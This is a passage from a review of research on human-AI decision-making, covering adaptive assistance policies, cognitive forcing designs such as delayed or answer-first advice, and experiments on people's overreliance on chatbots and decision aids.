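The step size *k* controls how far one result moves the score, and *g* controls how much future results count. Suppose a score is 0.50, *k* is 0.1 and *g* is 0. A correct answer raises the score to 0.55 and a wrong one lowers it to 0.45. Buçinca and colleagues set *g* to 0 when the goal was accuracy, so each score approximates the share of correct answers with that kind of help in that state. When the goal was learning, they set *g* to 0.99, because the benefit of help may come several questions later. The finished policy picks the assistance with the highest score.

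The training data for the policies came from 142 people, who each answered 24 questions with assistance assigned largely at random. Without random assignment, differences between people could have looked like differences between kinds of assistance. But the data include only about 3,400 decisions across 256 combinations of state and assistance, an average of 13 for each.

The accuracy policy mostly gave recommendations with explanations when the AI was right and usually gave no help when it was wrong. When the AI was wrong, it also offered help on demand to people low in need for cognition. This usually had the same effect as giving no help, because they opened the advice only 21% of the time, compared with 52% for people high in need for cognition. The learning policy favoured explanations without recommendations for people low in need for cognition, while recommendations with explanations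 also worked well for the other group.

### Accuracy improved, but learning mostly didn't

In the first test, with 316 people, the accuracy policy led to better decisions than always showing a recommendation and explanation. Participants high in need for cognition got 75% of questions right with the policy, compared with 59% for people alone and 71.4% for the AI alone. The second test, with 964 people, also compared the policy with always giving only an explanation and with choosing the assistance at random. The policy beat all three alternatives. This time, the participants low in need for cognition outperformed the AI, by 77% to 73%.

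The learning results were weaker. In the first test, people low in need for cognition did better on the final unaided questions after the learning policy than after the accuracy policy, but no better than people who had always seen recommendations with explanations. In the second test, the six policies produced no significant difference in learning for either group. Participants had fewer assisted questions in that test (15 instead of 21), which Buçinca and colleagues think may have left them too little to learn from. People high in need for cognition still believed they had learned more from the accuracy policy than from the learning policy.

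A policy trained for both accuracy and learning, with λ at 0.5, did about as well on each goal as the policy trained for that goal alone. The policy trained only for learning had no clear advantage, so this result is stronger evidence about accuracy than about learning.

In the second test, people low in need for cognition learned more when they always saw explanations alone than when they always saw explanations with recommendations, but they also followed the AI's errors more often. This complicates the usual account of overreliance, because if people overrely only when they aren't thinking, more learning should go with less overreliance. Buçinca and colleagues suggest that some people think about a misleading explanation and find it convincing. Both differences were only just significant (*p* = 0.04) and need to be replicated.

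A larger problem with the accuracy results is that the state included whether the AI was right, which the experimenters took from the answer key. Buçinca and colleagues acknowledge that this is unrealistic. A system in use would have to guess whether the AI was right, and using a mediocre guess can be worse than using none.

Suppose an AI is right in 70% of cases. A user follows 95% of its correct recommendations and 60% of its wrong ones. Without a recommendation, the user gets 60% of cases right, whether or not the AI would have been right. Always showing the recommendation gives 0.7 × 95% + 0.3 × 40% = 78.5% correct decisions. Hiding all the wrong recommendations and no others raises this to 84.5%. But if the system that decides what to hide classifies only three in four recommendations correctly, the result is 76.9%, because it hides many good ones. With this user, the system has to classify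 about 80% of recommendations correctly to match always showing them.

### Predicting when advice will help

Noti and Chen (2022), in *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers*, tested a learned policy for deciding when to show people an algorithm's advice. For each defendant, participants first estimated the risk of violating the terms of pretrial release, in steps of 10%. A model then used the case, the algorithm's risk estimate and the participant's own estimate to predict which of the two estimates was closer to the truth. Participants saw the algorithm's estimate only when the model predicted that it was closer. Noti and Chen had trained the model on 6,250 predictions from an earlier experiment.

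In the main experiment, 1,096 participants each judged 50 defendants. The table gives a linear score, which is 1 minus the error, and a quadratic score, which is 1 minus the squared error. For example, someone who puts the risk at 30% for a defendant who does violate the terms gets a linear score of 0.30 and a quadratic score of 0.51.

| When advice appeared | Correct choices about whether to advise | Linear score | Quadratic score |
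|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 52.5% | 0.560 | 0.719 |
| At random | 58.4% | 0.578 | 0.755 |
| Always | 42.0% | 0.578 | 0.770 |
| When the learned policy chose | 74.1% | 0.622 | 0.781 |
| Exactly when the algorithm was closer | 100% | 0.653 | 0.825 |

The learned policy beat constant advice even though it chose wrongly about a quarter of the time. It achieved 59% of the improvement that perfect timing would have brought over constant advice by the linear score, but only 20% by the quadratic score. The difference between the last two rows suggests how much Buçinca and colleagues' policy may have gained from the answer key.

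Part of the benefit may have come from people giving more weight to rarer advice. On average, people moved 81% of the way towards the algorithm's estimate when the learned policy decided when to show advice, compared with 32% when advice appeared every time. Timing can't be the whole reason, because people who received advice at random times moved 77% of the way. Among those people, the ones who happened to get less advice followed it more closely, which Noti and Chen call a scarcity effect. The drawback is that people will also take rare advice more seriously when the system shows it at the wrong moment.

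The better scores also came with a different mix of errors. If an estimate above 30% counts as high risk, people with the learned policy gave a high-risk estimate for 23% of the defendants who kept to their terms, compared with 38% under constant advice. But they missed 51% of the defendants who violated their terms, compared with 42% under constant advice. A court more concerned about missing violators might prefer constant advice.

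### Estimating what the person would get right

Noti and Chen's method always asks people for a first answer, so it can't save them that effort. In *Who Should I Trust*, Ma, Lei and colleagues (2023) estimate in advance whether the person or the AI is more likely to be right. They show the AI's recommendation immediately when the estimate favours the AI, and have the person answer first when it favours the person. These are effectively FASCAI's System 1 and System 2 nudges, so this experiment is the closest thing to a test of FASCAI's controller.

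Participants predicted whether people earned more than $50,000 a year. Each participant first judged 20 people without help. The software turned those answers into if-then rules, such as predicting a high income for older people with many years of education, and the participant corrected any that looked wrong. For each new case, the software found the ten most similar cases with known answers, applied the participant's rules to them, and counted how often the rules were right.

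Closer cases count for more. A case at distance *d* has weight *w* = 2 ÷ (2 + *d*). It contributes *w* + 0.5(1 − *w*) if the rules get it right and 0.5(1 − *w*) if they don't, so a very distant case contributes about 0.5 either way, as a coin toss would. At a distance of 2, the contributions are 0.75 and 0.25. If all ten cases were at that distance and the rules got eight right, the person's estimated chance of being right would be (8 × 0.75 + 2 × 0.25) ÷ 10 = 65%.

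In a small study, Ma and colleagues found no significant relationship between participants' stated confidence and their accuracy, which counts against the much easier method of asking people how sure they are. In a separate check with 30 people, the corrected rules predicted 81% of a person's later answers. When only the person or only the AI was right, the method picked the right one 76% of the time, compared with 67% for a rule based on the AI's confidence alone.

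The main experiment had 289 valid participants. Those given the adaptive order got 76.7% of cases right, compared with 72.0% for people who always saw the AI's recommendation and confidence, 72.1% for people alone and 70% for the AI alone. Two other uses of the same estimates did nearly as well. People got 75.8% right when shown both their own and the AI's estimated chances of being right, and 75.4% when the AI's recommendation, but not its explanation, was hidden in cases where the person seemed more likely to be right.

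The experiment had no group that always answered first, so it can't show that the adaptive order did better than a fixed System 2 nudge would have. About half of the participants with the adaptive order said that answering first made them think harder, but nearly as many said the order had little influence on them.

Advice also helps only if the person accepts it. *The Value of AI Advice* (2024) describes an advisor that estimates how likely a person is to accept a recommendation that contradicts their first answer, and uses that estimate to decide whether to offer advice. If the person accepts with probability *q*, and the AI's chance of being right exceeds theirs by *m*, advice improves expected accuracy by *q* × *m*. With *q* at 10% and *m* at 40 points, the gain is only 4 points, which may not be worth an interruption.

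### Modelling how assistance changes a judgement

Callaway, Hardy and Griffiths (2022) use the term "optimal nudging" for designing the best nudge for someone whose capacity to think is limited. Their framework is meant to predict how a nudge will affect such a person before anyone deploys it. *Decoding AI's Nudge*, by Li, Lu and Yin, applies the same idea to AI advice.

In their model, a person judges whether a patient has diabetes by weighting six facts, such as age and blood glucose. Immediate advice shifts all the weights towards the AI's answer, or away from it if the person distrusts AI, and the shift grows with the AI's confidence. When advice follows the person's first answer, the shift depends on whether the AI agrees with that answer. An explanation without a recommendation draws the person's attention to the facts it highlights.

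Li, Lu and Yin fitted the model to decisions by 202 people. It predicted 80% of final decisions under immediate advice, compared with 77% for the best alternative. For explanations alone, it did slightly worse than a standard statistical method (71.5% against 72.8%). It predicted only 67% of the decisions people made without help, and that error would carry over to any system that used the model to choose a nudge.

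Li, Lu and Yin also gave participants three puzzles with tempting wrong answers, a common test of whether people check their intuitions. Immediate advice influenced the reflective participants more than the intuitive ones. The opposite would be more likely if immediate advice worked mainly by reaching people while they were thinking fast. Li, Lu and Yin suggest that the reflective participants had noticed the accuracy of the AI, which was right 87% of the time.

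### What a system has to know about the person

Each method depends on different information about the user and fails in its own way when that information is wrong.

| Method | What it needs to know | What happens if that is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Rastogi and colleagues | That extra time helps people when the AI's confidence is low and not when it is high | The AI's confident errors get the least scrutiny |
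| Buçinca and colleagues | Need for cognition, starting knowledge and recent accuracy | Someone wrongly classed as low in need for cognition gets help on demand, opens it and sees the AI's error |
| Noti and Chen | The person's first answer, and whether the algorithm's is closer | Advice pulls a good answer off course, or a bad answer goes unchallenged |
| Ma and colleagues | The person's decision rules | Someone it overrates may cling to a wrong first answer, and someone it underrates may anchor on a wrong recommendation |
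| *The Value of AI Advice* | How likely the person is to accept a contradiction | A person who would have listened never hears the correction |

Few systems allow for such mistakes. *Adaptive Human-AI Collaboration* (Moghaddam and Alipour, 2026) reviewed 50 works on AI that adapts to people, and only ten represented any uncertainty about the human. Nine learned from data when to intervene, and six used fixed rules or thresholds. Only 11 observed people beyond a single episode, so most could not show whether a policy keeps working as its users change.

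Some newer work addresses these gaps. The system in *More Than Irrational* (2025) continually estimates the user's cognitive limits. It uses that estimate to learn whether to do nothing, suggest an action or offer a memory hint, weighing the expected benefit of intervening against the drawbacks. *When not to help* (2025) models when to advise someone who may have stopped heeding advice, but it assumes that the advice is always right, which removes the main reason for slowing anyone down.

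*AI-Assisted Decision Making with Human Learning* (2025) considers a person who learns over repeated decisions while an algorithm chooses which facts they see. The algorithm can choose facts the person already interprets well, which leads to better decisions now, or more informative facts the person doesn't yet understand. The paper proves that the more weight the algorithm gives to future decisions, the more it should favour the informative facts, even though decisions will be worse until the person has learned to use them.

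## Does delaying or withholding advice help people catch AI errors?

Holding back an AI's advice can help people catch its errors, but it can also lead them to miss some of its correct advice, so overall accuracy has changed little in most experiments. The experiments tested decision aids that give a single recommendation, such as which food to replace or whether two faces match. Unlike the adaptive systems described above, these designs treat every case the same way.

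### Three forcing designs in a meal task

Buçinca and colleagues introduced cognitive forcing functions to research on AI advice with their 2021 experiment on Mechanical Turk. The 199 participants looked at photographs of meals and had to swap the ingredient highest in carbohydrate for one with less carbohydrate and a similar flavour. They chose both ingredients from lists of about ten options, so guessing would find the right ingredient to replace about 10% of the time and get the whole swap right about 1% of the time.

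The researchers simulated the AI so that they could control its mistakes. It recognised the ingredient with the most carbohydrate in 75% of the meals. In the others, it missed that ingredient and suggested replacing the one with the second-most carbohydrate, which was a low-carbohydrate food. The AI listed the ingredients it had recognised, so an attentive participant could notice that one was missing.

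Each participant used two randomly chosen designs and answered 12 scored questions with each, three of which the AI got wrong. Some worked without AI. Others saw the AI's suggestion and explanation immediately, in one version with its confidence when it was unsure. The three forcing designs were:

- on demand, in which people saw the suggestion only if they clicked a button
- update, in which people made their choices alone, then saw the suggestion and could change their answer
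- wait, in which a message said for 30 seconds that the AI was processing the image, and the suggestion then appeared

None of these asked people to argue against the AI, although later papers sometimes describe them that way. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), for instance, says users had to explicitly consider why a suggestion might be wrong.

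The main results combine the three forcing designs and the two immediate ones:

| | No AI | Immediate advice | Forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right ingredient, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right ingredient, AI wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI's wrong ingredient | – | 64% | 48% |
| Whole swap right, all meals | 17% | 35% | 33% |
| Whole swap right, AI wrong | 18% | 3% | 9% |
| Followed the AI's whole wrong swap | – | 30% | 26% |

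When the AI was wrong, immediate advice reduced the share of people who found the right ingredient from 49% to 8%. Cognitive forcing raised that share by 19 percentage points, but people still did much worse than if they had never seen the AI's suggestion. The often-quoted fall in overreliance from 64% to 48% applies only to the first of the two choices. For the whole swap, overreliance fell from 30% to 26%, which was not statistically significant.

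Overall accuracy was about the same with forcing and immediate advice. Judging from the figures, when the AI was right, people found the right ingredient about 72% of the time with immediate advice and 67% with forcing. These rough estimates would explain why a 19-point gain on a quarter of the meals raised overall accuracy by only one point.

The three forcing designs did not differ significantly from each other, so the experiment can't show which works best, or whether all three work.

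Participants rated the forcing designs as more complex than immediate advice (2.95 versus 2.64 out of 5), but they found the task no more difficult. People who liked and trusted their design more tended to do worse when the AI was wrong. A company that picks the design users prefer could easily end up with the one that makes AI errors hardest to catch.

### Did forcing help some people more than others?

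Buçinca and colleagues also divided participants at the midpoint of their scores on a four-item questionnaire about need for cognition. They concluded that forcing mainly benefited people who enjoy effortful thinking, and warned that it could widen the gap between the two groups. How far the data support this depends on the measure:

| When the AI was wrong | High need for cognition: immediate → forcing | Low need for cognition: immediate → forcing |
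|---|---|---|
| Right ingredient | 8% → 29% | 9% → 26% |
| Whole swap right | 2% → 11% | 3% → 6% |
| Followed the AI's wrong ingredient | 77% → 57% | 50% → 37% |

Both groups became significantly better at finding the right ingredient, by 21 and 17 points. On the other two measures, only the high group improved significantly. But Buçinca and colleagues tested each group separately, and a significant result in only one doesn't establish that the groups differ. The low group's overreliance also fell by 13 points.

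Surprisingly, with immediate advice, people who enjoy thinking followed the AI's wrong ingredient suggestion 77% of the time, compared with 50% for people who enjoy it less. The second group was no better at finding the right answer. They more often picked a different wrong ingredient (38% against 16%), which accounts for part of their lower overreliance.

People high in need for cognition seemed to benefit most from the forcing designs, but they trusted them less than immediate advice and were less keen to use them. Among people low in need for cognition, ratings of the two approaches hardly differed. Buçinca and colleagues suggest that stricter designs might therefore suit people who are less inclined to think hard, since they may need them more and may also be less bothered by them.

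### Face matching with a highly accurate AI

In *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026) tested delayed advice with a much more accurate AI. Participants judged whether two photographs showed the same man, helped by an openly available face-recognition model that judged 92.5% of the pairs correctly. The researchers preregistered their three experiments, meaning they recorded their plans in advance.

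In the first experiment, 80 people saw the AI's answer immediately for half of the pairs and could request it for the other half. They requested it for 27% of those pairs, and overall accuracy was about the same either way. People followed the advice more readily when they had asked for it, probably because they asked when they were unsure. This helped them when the AI was right but not when it was wrong.

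Any protection against AI errors came from the cases in which people didn't ask for advice. When the AI was wrong, their odds of answering correctly were about twice as high as with immediate advice. When it was right, their odds were 28% lower. The AI was right far more often than it was wrong, so the smaller loss offset the larger gain. Similarly, when the mammogram readers in Kunar's study could request the prompt, they raised fewer false alarms but missed more cancers.

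In the second experiment, 77 people always saw the AI's answer, but sometimes had to ask if they wanted to see a similarity score for the two faces. They asked in 13% of cases, seemingly because they already doubted the AI's answer. When they asked, they were less likely to follow the AI, and also less accurate because its answer was usually right.

Papenkordt (2024) found almost the opposite in an object-classification task, according to Kokje and colleagues. People who requested an explanation relied on the AI more. They rejected less of its correct advice but accepted its errors as often as before. A request can evidently mean that someone doubts their own answer or the AI's. The system would need to distinguish the two before treating a request as a sign of careful checking.

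In the third experiment, 86 people judged some pairs alone and others with immediate advice. For the remaining pairs, they answered first and saw the AI's answer only if it contradicted theirs. With this last design, 93.2% of final answers were correct, slightly above the AI's own 92.5%. With immediate advice, about 92.3% were correct, and the difference between the two designs was not significant.

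When the AI contradicted them, people were good at judging whether to switch to its answer. They switched 59% of the time when the AI was right and they were wrong, but only 16% of the time when the AI was wrong and they were right. They were also more confident when they rejected wrong advice than when they accepted correct advice.

However, people agreed with more of the AI's errors under this design. In 26% of the cases the AI got wrong, people had made the same mistake in their first answer, so the system showed them no advice. When those cases are included, people's final answers matched the AI's errors 38% of the time, compared with 28% under immediate advice. Kokje and colleagues report lower overreliance because they count only the wrong advice that people actually saw. People also rejected correct advice less often (4% of the time, down from 6%), which is why overall accuracy was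 slightly higher.

Part of the problem comes from using yes-or-no questions. If the AI is wrong and a person disagrees with it, the person must be right, so showing them the contradiction can only lead them to change a correct first answer. This design can improve first answers only when the AI is right.

Kokje and colleagues suggest that delayed advice may suit high-risk settings such as passport control, where some scepticism is useful. Their third experiment is a reason for caution, because an officer who made the same mistake as the software would receive no warning. But each participant saw only three AI errors with each design, or about 260 judgements per design across all participants, so the figures for those errors are imprecise.

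### Answering first in courts, lending and radiology

Green and Chen (2019), in *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, compared several ways of presenting an algorithm's risk estimate, including filling it in as the default answer and explaining it. In the study, 1,156 people estimated how likely defendants were to violate the terms of their pretrial release, and 732 estimated how likely borrowers were to default on their loans.

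In both settings, people did best when they made an estimate, saw the algorithm's and then estimated again. Fogliato and colleagues describe the improvement as marginal. They also mention an earlier experiment with a similar set-up, in which Fogliato and other researchers found no difference in accuracy between answering first and seeing the advice immediately.

Green and Chen's participants made better predictions but didn't get better at recognising errors. Under every design, they couldn't judge their own accuracy or the algorithm's, and they didn't adjust how much they relied on the algorithm to match its performance. Their predictions may have improved because answering first gave them two estimates to combine, which can improve accuracy even if the person can't tell which one is wrong.

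In Fogliato and colleagues' study, veterinary radiologists who answered before seeing the AI's output were right on 90% of all findings, and those who saw it immediately were right on 91%. The AI alone was right on 94%. With only 19 people, the study couldn't reliably measure such a small difference between the groups. But when an AI is more accurate than its users, relying on it less can easily lower their accuracy.

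Answering before seeing the AI's output didn't noticeably slow the radiologists down. Both groups averaged about 190 seconds per image, although individual averages ranged from just over one minute to more than six. Radiologists who saw the output immediately may have used some of that time to consider it more carefully.

The radiologists who answered before seeing the AI's advice found the AI less useful and were less likely to want a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with it. This could be a drawback, because disagreeing with a fairly accurate AI is a good reason to consult someone else. Some may have felt less need to consult a colleague because they had already committed to a diagnosis.

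*Confirmation bias in AI-assisted decision-making* (Bashkirova and Krpan, 2024) found that psychologists trusted an AI's mental health triage recommendations more, and accepted them more often, when the recommendations matched their own judgement. Having people answer before they see the AI's advice ensures that they have a judgement to compare with it, which could lead them to treat agreement as proof that both are right and disagreement as a sign that the AI is wrong.

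### Making people wait

Software designers usually try to make programs respond as quickly as possible. Park, Barber and colleagues (2019) questioned whether this is right for consequential decisions such as parole. In *A Slow Algorithm Improves Users’ Assessments of the Algorithm’s Accuracy*, they found that people judged an algorithm's accuracy better when it responded slowly. Buçinca and colleagues based their 30-second wait on this finding, expecting people to form their own hypothesis during the wait and then check whether the AI's explanation supported it.

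Delaying advice could also reduce reliance on it without making anyone think harder. *Slow response times undermine trust in algorithmic but not human* (2020) reports that people trust an algorithm's predictions less when they arrive slowly. People expect prediction to be hard for humans, so they take a slow answer from a person as a sign of effort and quality. They don't do this with algorithms because they expect prediction to be easy for a machine.

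If waiting gives people time to think, they should reject more wrong advice without rejecting much more correct advice. If it only makes the software look bad, they should reject more of both. The meal experiment can't show which explanation is right because its main results combine waiting with the other forcing designs.

In Rastogi and colleagues' experiment with student records, extra seconds led people to reject more of the deliberately reversed predictions but no more of the others, which provides some support for the value of thinking time. However, participants could see the AI's prediction throughout, so they had extra time to examine it, whereas someone waiting for a recommendation can only examine the problem.

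Designers can also withhold part of an answer. *AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues, 2026) summarises an experiment by de Jong and colleagues (2025) that showed people only part of an AI's solution. People relied on wrong answers less than when they were given no explanation, but showing the complete solution worked better. Leaving part out may have encouraged people to think, but it also gave them less to check.

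### When the AI is biased

In a study by Vejandla and colleagues (2026), 373 participants made decisions about the risk of violence in psychiatric emergencies with help from a biased AI. Poonsiriwong and colleagues report that three forcing designs failed to reduce the AI's biasing effect on those decisions, particularly among people low in need for cognition.

Bias may be harder to catch than the errors in the meal task. A participant who saw rice on a plate could notice that the AI had left it off its list. But a biased recommendation to treat a patient as dangerous may look reasonable on its own. To see the bias, someone would have to compare how the AI treats similar patients of different races or religions, and a person considering a single case can't do that however long they think.

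Changing the content of the advice may work better. *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making* (2022) describes an experiment in which 438 clinicians and 516 non-experts read eight summaries of calls to a fictitious crisis hotline about men in mental health emergencies. For each call, they decided whether to send medical help or contact the police. The instructions advised them to call the police only if they thought the man might become violent.

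The experimenters randomly varied the men's race and religion, so the same summary could describe a white man to one participant and a Black man to another. Biased recommendations about whom to call influenced people's decisions, but descriptive flags, which gave the AI's assessment without telling people what to do, did not. Letting people work out what an assessment means for their decision may be more useful than delaying a recommendation that already contains the bias.

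### What medicine learned from slowing doctors down

The medical research behind forcing functions mostly concerns doctors' own first impressions rather than advice from a machine. Buçinca and colleagues found it encouraging, citing studies in which steps built into the decision improved diagnoses more than teaching doctors about bias did. Other trials had less encouraging results, especially when doctors received only general advice to take more care.

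In *The Etiology of Diagnostic Errors*, Norman and colleagues (2014) asked some residents (doctors in specialist training) to diagnose written cases quickly and others to be careful and thorough. The careful group took longer but was no more accurate. A doctor who doesn't know that a combination of symptoms suggests a particular disease won't learn it from extra time alone.

O’Sullivan and Schofield (2019), in *A cognitive forcing tool to mitigate cognitive bias*, tested a more structured way of prompting reflection. In a randomised trial, medical professionals from the UK, Ireland and North America worked through cases written to provoke biased reasoning, either with or without the tool. Error rates did not differ significantly between the groups. In separate interviews, 20 doctors thought aloud while solving cases, and they generally felt that the tool had helped, but the trial results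 did not support that impression.

The wider evidence is more mixed than these two trials suggest. *Dual-process cognitive interventions to enhance diagnostic reasoning* (Lambe et al., 2016) reviewed 28 studies and found the most consistent benefits from guided reflection, in which doctors typically list the findings for and against a diagnosis and the alternatives that might fit better. Most of the studies involved students or early-career doctors, so they provide less evidence about experienced specialists.

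Guided reflection gives doctors a specific task, while telling them to be careful leaves them to decide how to use the time. Common AI designs fall somewhere in between. Some require people to answer before seeing the AI's advice, which makes them commit to a view but doesn't make them look for evidence against it. Others make people wait 30 seconds without requiring an answer.

### What separates the successes from the failures

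Holding back advice works best when people could have reached the right answer alone and immediate advice would have stopped them. The meal task met both conditions, since people without AI found the right ingredient in 49% of the meals the AI got wrong, and immediate advice reduced this to 8%. In face matching, people's first answers were right in 74% of the cases the AI got wrong, and people with immediate advice were right in about 72%, so a delay could recover very little accuracy.

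The table compares people's accuracy with immediate advice and with the alternative design in three of the experiments. Some figures come from simple arithmetic on the published results. For the X-rays, the second and third rows cover only the findings that the researchers expected experts to disagree about least.

| | Meals: immediate → forcing | Faces: immediate → shown only on disagreement | X-rays: immediate → answer first |
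|---|---|---|---|
| AI's own accuracy | 75% | 92.5% | 94% |
| Accuracy when the AI was wrong | 8% → 27% | 72% → 62% | 62% → 66% |
| Accuracy when the AI was right | 72% → 67% | 94% → 96% | 96% → 94% |
| Accuracy over all cases | 56% → 57% | 92% → 93% | 91% → 90% |

People's skill at the task probably explains some of the difference. Participants in the meal experiment were right less than half the time without AI, so they had good reason to rely on it. People matching faces were right about 88% of the time before seeing any advice and could more easily trust their own judgment. The number of possible answers also matters. On a yes-or-no question, a person and an AI that are both wrong always agree. With ten ingredients to choose from, they can give different wrong answers, and the disagreement gives the person a reason to look again.

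People also have to be able to detect the error. They could compare the AI's list of ingredients with the photograph, but nobody can check a prediction that a borrower will default until the loan is due. Some researchers explain overreliance by arguing that people check advice when they judge the benefit to be worth the effort. On that view, a delay would do little for someone who still has no practical way to check.

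Because reducing overreliance can increase underreliance, a forcing design has to be more selective when the AI is more accurate. With an AI as accurate as the face-matching model, cutting overreliance by 30 points would raise overall accuracy by only 2.25 points, and a 2.4-point rise in underreliance would cancel that gain. The design could still be worth using if the AI's errors did much more harm than the extra human errors, as they might if the software tended to miss cancers and its users tended to order unnecessary scans.

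## Do the same methods work with chatbots and generated text?

People use chatbots differently when they have to answer first, click through a warning or respond to questions about the AI's work. There is much less evidence that these methods help them catch a chatbot's mistakes. Some of the most encouraging results come from experiments in which the chatbot's advice was always or mostly good.

Chatbots also differ from decision aids that give a single recommendation. People choose when to consult a chatbot and what to ask, and its answer may include a persuasive explanation or run to several pages. People can easily make their own diagnosis before seeing the AI's, but few would write their own report before asking a chatbot for one.

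### What people do when nothing slows them down

*Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) reports three preregistered experiments with 1,372 people in total. Participants worked on seven puzzles adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test, which uses questions with tempting wrong answers. In the best-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents, but many people immediately think it costs 10.

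Most participants had ChatGPT (running GPT-4o) on the same page and could use it as much or as little as they liked. Hidden instructions made it give the correct answer to randomly selected puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to the others. Both kinds of answer came with a short explanation.

In the first experiment, 359 people worked on puzzles in a laboratory, some with a chatbot and some without. Those with the chatbot consulted it on just over half of the puzzles. When they did, they followed 93% of its correct answers and 80% of its wrong ones. Compared with people who had no chatbot, they were 25 percentage points more accurate when it was set to be right and about 15 points less accurate when it was set to be wrong. *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* calls this pattern "the behavioral signature of cognitive surrender", or adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny.

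The table shows accuracy in all three experiments. For the second, the chatbot columns include only people who consulted the chatbot at least twice. The figures for working alone in the second and third experiments come from one puzzle per person, so they are less precise.

| | Alone | Chatbot right | Chatbot wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1 | 45.8% | 71.0% | 31.5% |
| Experiment 2, no time limit | 46.9% | 80.0% | 20.4% |
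| Experiment 2, 30 seconds per puzzle | 32.6% | 71.3% | 12.1% |
| Experiment 3, no rewards or feedback | 42.4% | 68.5% | 30.7% |
| Experiment 3, rewards and feedback | 64.2% | 81.0% | 45.5% |

People with the chatbot were also more confident. In the first experiment, they rated their confidence at 77% on average, compared with 65% for people without it. Because the chatbot was right about half the time, their average accuracy was about 51%, only five points higher than for people working alone. Their confidence rose about twice as much as their accuracy, and it was not significantly lower among those who happened to receive more wrong answers from the chatbot.

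Shaw and Nave expected a 30-second limit to make people rely on the chatbot more, but in their second experiment people consulted it slightly less often under the limit (50% of the time, compared with 54% without the limit) and followed its wrong answers about as often. They also say that a correct chatbot buffered the effects of time pressure. People under the limit did do much better with a correct chatbot than without one. But across all three experiments combined, the limit reduced accuracy by the same 13.5 points whether people worked alone or had a correct chatbot.

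In the third experiment, some participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer, and learned immediately whether they had been right. They rejected 42% of the chatbot's wrong answers, compared with 20% in the group without rewards or feedback. They also followed slightly more of its correct answers (92% versus 88%), so they weren't simply trusting it less.

Even so, people with rewards and feedback were about 19 points less accurate with a wrong chatbot than when working alone, compared with 12 points for the other group. The first group had become much better at solving the puzzles alone, so they had more correct answers to lose. The experiment can't separate the effect of the money from that of the feedback. This matters because an employer could pay for accuracy, but people rarely learn within seconds whether a real decision was right.

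### Surrender or reasonable trust?

Shaw and Nave use these results to argue that System 1 and System 2 no longer cover everything that goes into a decision, because people now get some of their reasoning from machines. They add a System 3 for this artificial reasoning, which they define as external, automated, data-driven and dynamic (it responds to what the person does).

In their theory, a person can use System 3 in several ways. In cognitive offloading, they delegate part of the work but keep thinking about the problem, as someone might with a calculator. In cognitive surrender, they take the AI's answer as their own without checking it. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) makes the same distinction, describing surrender as an AI's output replacing a user's judgement rather than supporting it.

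The experiments can't show which of these a participant was doing, because Shaw and Nave inferred it from the answers. When someone consulted the chatbot and it was wrong, adopting its answer counted as surrender, and rejecting it and solving the puzzle counted as offloading. Across the three experiments, 73% of these cases were surrender, 20% were offloading, and in the remaining 7% people rejected the chatbot's answer but still got the puzzle wrong. This measure classifies someone who read the explanation carefully and found it convincing as having surrendered, and it leaves out anyone who copied a correct answer without reading the explanation.

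The measure also includes people who would have made the same mistake alone. The chatbot's wrong answers were the ones people tend to think of first, and people without a chatbot got more than half of the puzzles wrong. In the first experiment, participants consulted the chatbot and adopted its answer on about 42% of the puzzles where it was set to be wrong, but their accuracy on those puzzles was only about 14 points lower than that of people working alone. This suggests that the chatbot's answer replaced one that would have been right in only roughly a third of these cases. In many of the others, the chatbot probably confirmed a mistake the person was already inclined to make.

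Another objection is that following a usually reliable source can be sensible. Shaw and Nave accept that surrender is "not inherently irrational" and may even be the best policy when a system is statistically better than the person. Their participants had no warning that the chatbot would be wrong half the time, and they had reason to expect better from ChatGPT's record elsewhere. Someone who believed they had consulted a good source would also have reason to be more confident.

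Shaw and Nave argue that feedback helps to settle whether people followed the chatbot because they thought it was accurate. If they did, seeing it make mistakes should make them follow it less. People with feedback did reject twice as many wrong answers. They still adopted most of the wrong answers, but a few mistakes shouldn't cancel out a long good record. Suppose someone has seen a chatbot get nine out of ten similar questions right, then consults it on all six of the puzzles where it is available and learns that it got three wrong. Its record is now 12 out of 16, or 75%, which is still better than the 64% that people with rewards and feedback achieved alone.

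The strongest evidence that this trust is unreasonable is that the puzzles are easy to check. If the ball costs 10 cents, the bat costs $1.10 and the total is $1.20, so the answer is wrong. Someone who can do that sum in seconds has less excuse for relying on the chatbot's reputation than someone asking about a rare disease. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) suggests testing whether people delegate appropriately or defer to a system beyond the abilities it has demonstrated.

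It also helps to separate how often people delegate to AI from how well they choose when to do so, as *Position* (2026) does. In the third experiment, people without rewards or feedback followed the chatbot's correct answers 8 points more often than its wrong ones. With rewards and feedback, the difference was 34.5 points. This second group was much better at telling good answers from bad ones, though it still followed the chatbot most of the time. A study that measured only how often people followed the chatbot would have missed most of this improvement.

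These results can be explained without a third system. System 1 and System 2 are kinds of thinking a person does, whereas System 3 is an outside source of answers. Someone who adopts a chatbot's answer still has to ask for it, read it and decide to accept it, and the older theories can describe those steps as fast or slow. The experiments also had no group that received the same answers from a human expert or a textbook. If people would have followed those sources just as readily, the results would be evidence about trust in advice rather than about a new form of cognition.

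Ganapini, one of FASCAI's designers, is among the researchers who proposed a rival label, "System 0", for AI that filters and arranges information before a person starts to think about it. *Position* describes System 0 as a theoretical proposal that has not yet been tested directly. System 3 has more data behind it, but automation bias would also make people's accuracy rise and fall with the chatbot's.

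Shaw and Nave's experiments show that people will often adopt a fluent wrong answer they could have checked, even when they have money at stake. The experiments can't establish the pair's broader view that System 3 is as influential in today's decisions as intuition and deliberation, because they used seven short puzzles and a chatbot rigged to fail half the time. Wharton Executive Education (2026), part of the business school where Shaw and Nave work, reports that view and has already presented the theory to managers.

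### Answering before asking

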